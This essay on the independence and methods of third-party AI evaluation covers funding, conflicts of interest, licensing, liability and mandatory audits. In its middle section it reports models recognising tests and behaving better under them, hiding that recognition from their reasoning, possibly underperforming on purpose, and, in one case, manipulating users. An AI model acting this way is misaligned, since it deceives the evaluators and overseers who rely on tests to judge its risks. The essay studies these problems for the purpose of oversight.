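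Outsiders can check paid AI tests more easily than financial audits, because they can repeat many of the tests on a released model but can't inspect a company's private accounts. If a paid evaluator reported that a model refused dangerous requests, an academic could try similar requests and publish the answers. The risk of exposure should discourage blatant favouritism, but not in tests of unreleased models or internal controls, which outsiders can't repeat.

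Replacing fees with donations would remove only one source of pressure. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard. The standard's checklist covers evaluators' current jobs with the developer or a competitor, but not recent jobs or job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for a November assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The form correctly recorded no simultaneous employment but did not capture the conflict. Asking about past and prospective jobs would be an easy improvement, but Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 can't address an evaluator's hope of being invited back.

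Auditors who work inside a developer also face social pressure, whoever pays them. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko cites Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays, then find it harder to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Rotating staff would help, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works.

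### A shortage of methods as well as money

More money would relieve some of the evaluators' difficulties by paying for more computing power, better salaries and expensive test materials. But a larger budget can't buy reliable methods for some of the questions evaluators most want to answer, because those methods don't exist yet.

Models may behave differently during a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning when someone is evaluating them. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously, and to reason at greater length and more critically, when the person seemed to work at an AI laboratory. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, a useful clue for evaluators that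 no longer appears in newer models' reasoning. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, "We don't really know how to solve it as a field."

Running more tests wouldn't solve the problem of models behaving better when they recognise a test. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, evaluators would measure a rate of about 1 per cent. Increasing the number of tests from 1,000 to 100,000 would shrink the margin of error from about 0.6 percentage points either way to about 0.06, but the estimate would still be about 1 per cent. The evaluators would have spent up to a hundred times as much to become more confident in an estimate that is about a fifth of the true rate.

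Chiodo suggests observing models when they don't appear to know they are being watched. That could give a more realistic estimate of how often they misbehave, but Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't let evaluators anticipate new problems. A model might behave well in a million ordinary conversations because nobody has yet asked it to do something dangerous.

Results may also fail to apply outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that making results informative beyond the settings tested is very difficult. Agents make this harder because they take many steps and can encounter far more situations than anyone can test. Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that an outside auditor may have to test an agent's components one at a time and then judge whether the whole is probably safe, even though components that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

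Testing groups of AI agents can suffer from a shortage of both staff and methods. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong. Money could have paid for more human readers, but they wouldn't have fixed the other problem Greenblatt described, a lack of good approaches for understanding what AI systems are doing and aiming for when many work together.

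Testing still has value despite these limits. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Tests of dangerous knowledge are also informative when a model does well, because it can't fake expertise it lacks. A poor result is harder to interpret, since the model may be deliberately underperforming.

Beyond a certain point, funders would therefore do more good by paying for research on better tests than by repeating today's. Commercial firms have a weak incentive to do that research openly, because competitors could use the results without paying. Vals keeps some of its test sets private, which stops developers from training models on them but also makes it harder for other evaluators to learn from them. Governments and donors are better placed to pay for methods that everyone can use.

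### What each remedy would fix

Public funding, licensing, liability and mandatory audits address different problems, so they aren't interchangeable.

| Remedy | Problem it could fix | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Nobody has enough reason to buy tests that protect everyone | Developers can still refuse access |
| Licensing | Clients can't tell good evaluators from bad ones | It doesn't make anyone hire an evaluator |
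| Liability | Developers don't pay for most of the harm they might cause | A disaster could cost more than a developer can pay |
| Mandatory audits | Developers can avoid outside checks | The required audit may be shallow |

Public money is the most direct way to close the gap in the example. A government could pay $5 million for the weapon test and prevent $50 million of expected harm. It could commission a commercial firm rather than employ testers itself, which would keep the advantage of fast hiring without letting the developer choose the testers. It would still need the developer's cooperation or a legal right to test the model.

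Licensing could deter evaluators from going easy on developers to keep their business, because they would risk losing their licences. Fathom wants governments to license private verifiers and withdraw the licences of bad ones. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft part of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 that provides for such verifiers.

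Fathom's plan also uses liability to attract developers. A verified company would gain a legal presumption that it had acted carefully, much like the one in the early draft of California's SB 813, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. But developers would then have a reason to prefer the easiest test that earned this protection. Wahl reports that Partnership on AI has doubts about a broader version, a blanket exemption from liability, partly because evaluation science is still immature. A presumption would be safer if it covered only the risks that the verifier had tested.

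Stricter liability would make developers pay for more of the harm. In the example, the test is worth buying only if the developer expects a bill of at least $10 billion. But a company with $5 billion in assets can't pay that much, so raising the legal penalty to $10 billion wouldn't make the test worth buying. Victims might also struggle to prove that the harm wouldn't have happened without a particular model.

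Mandatory audits don't depend on whether a developer thinks testing is worthwhile. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* argues that evaluations make sense only where regulations require action on the results, and that they draw effort away from passing such regulations. The first claim is too strong, since Google reduced Gemini's willingness to manipulate users after FAR.AI reported it, though no law required the change. But a developer can ignore a voluntary finding when fixing the problem would be expensive.

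What a mandate requires matters as much as whether one exists. The Illinois audits will focus on internal controls and compliance, much like the services the Big Four already sell. The law could therefore bring these firms new business without adding any tests for dangerous capabilities. Kokotajlo wants the law to specify how extensive third-party evaluations should be.

No test can establish that a model is safe, so legislators can't reasonably require an evaluator to certify that it is. But they can require companies to give evaluators what they already know how to use, such as enough time, relevant records and interviews with staff. The EU's code of practice partly does this. According to MINT Research, it requires companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time.
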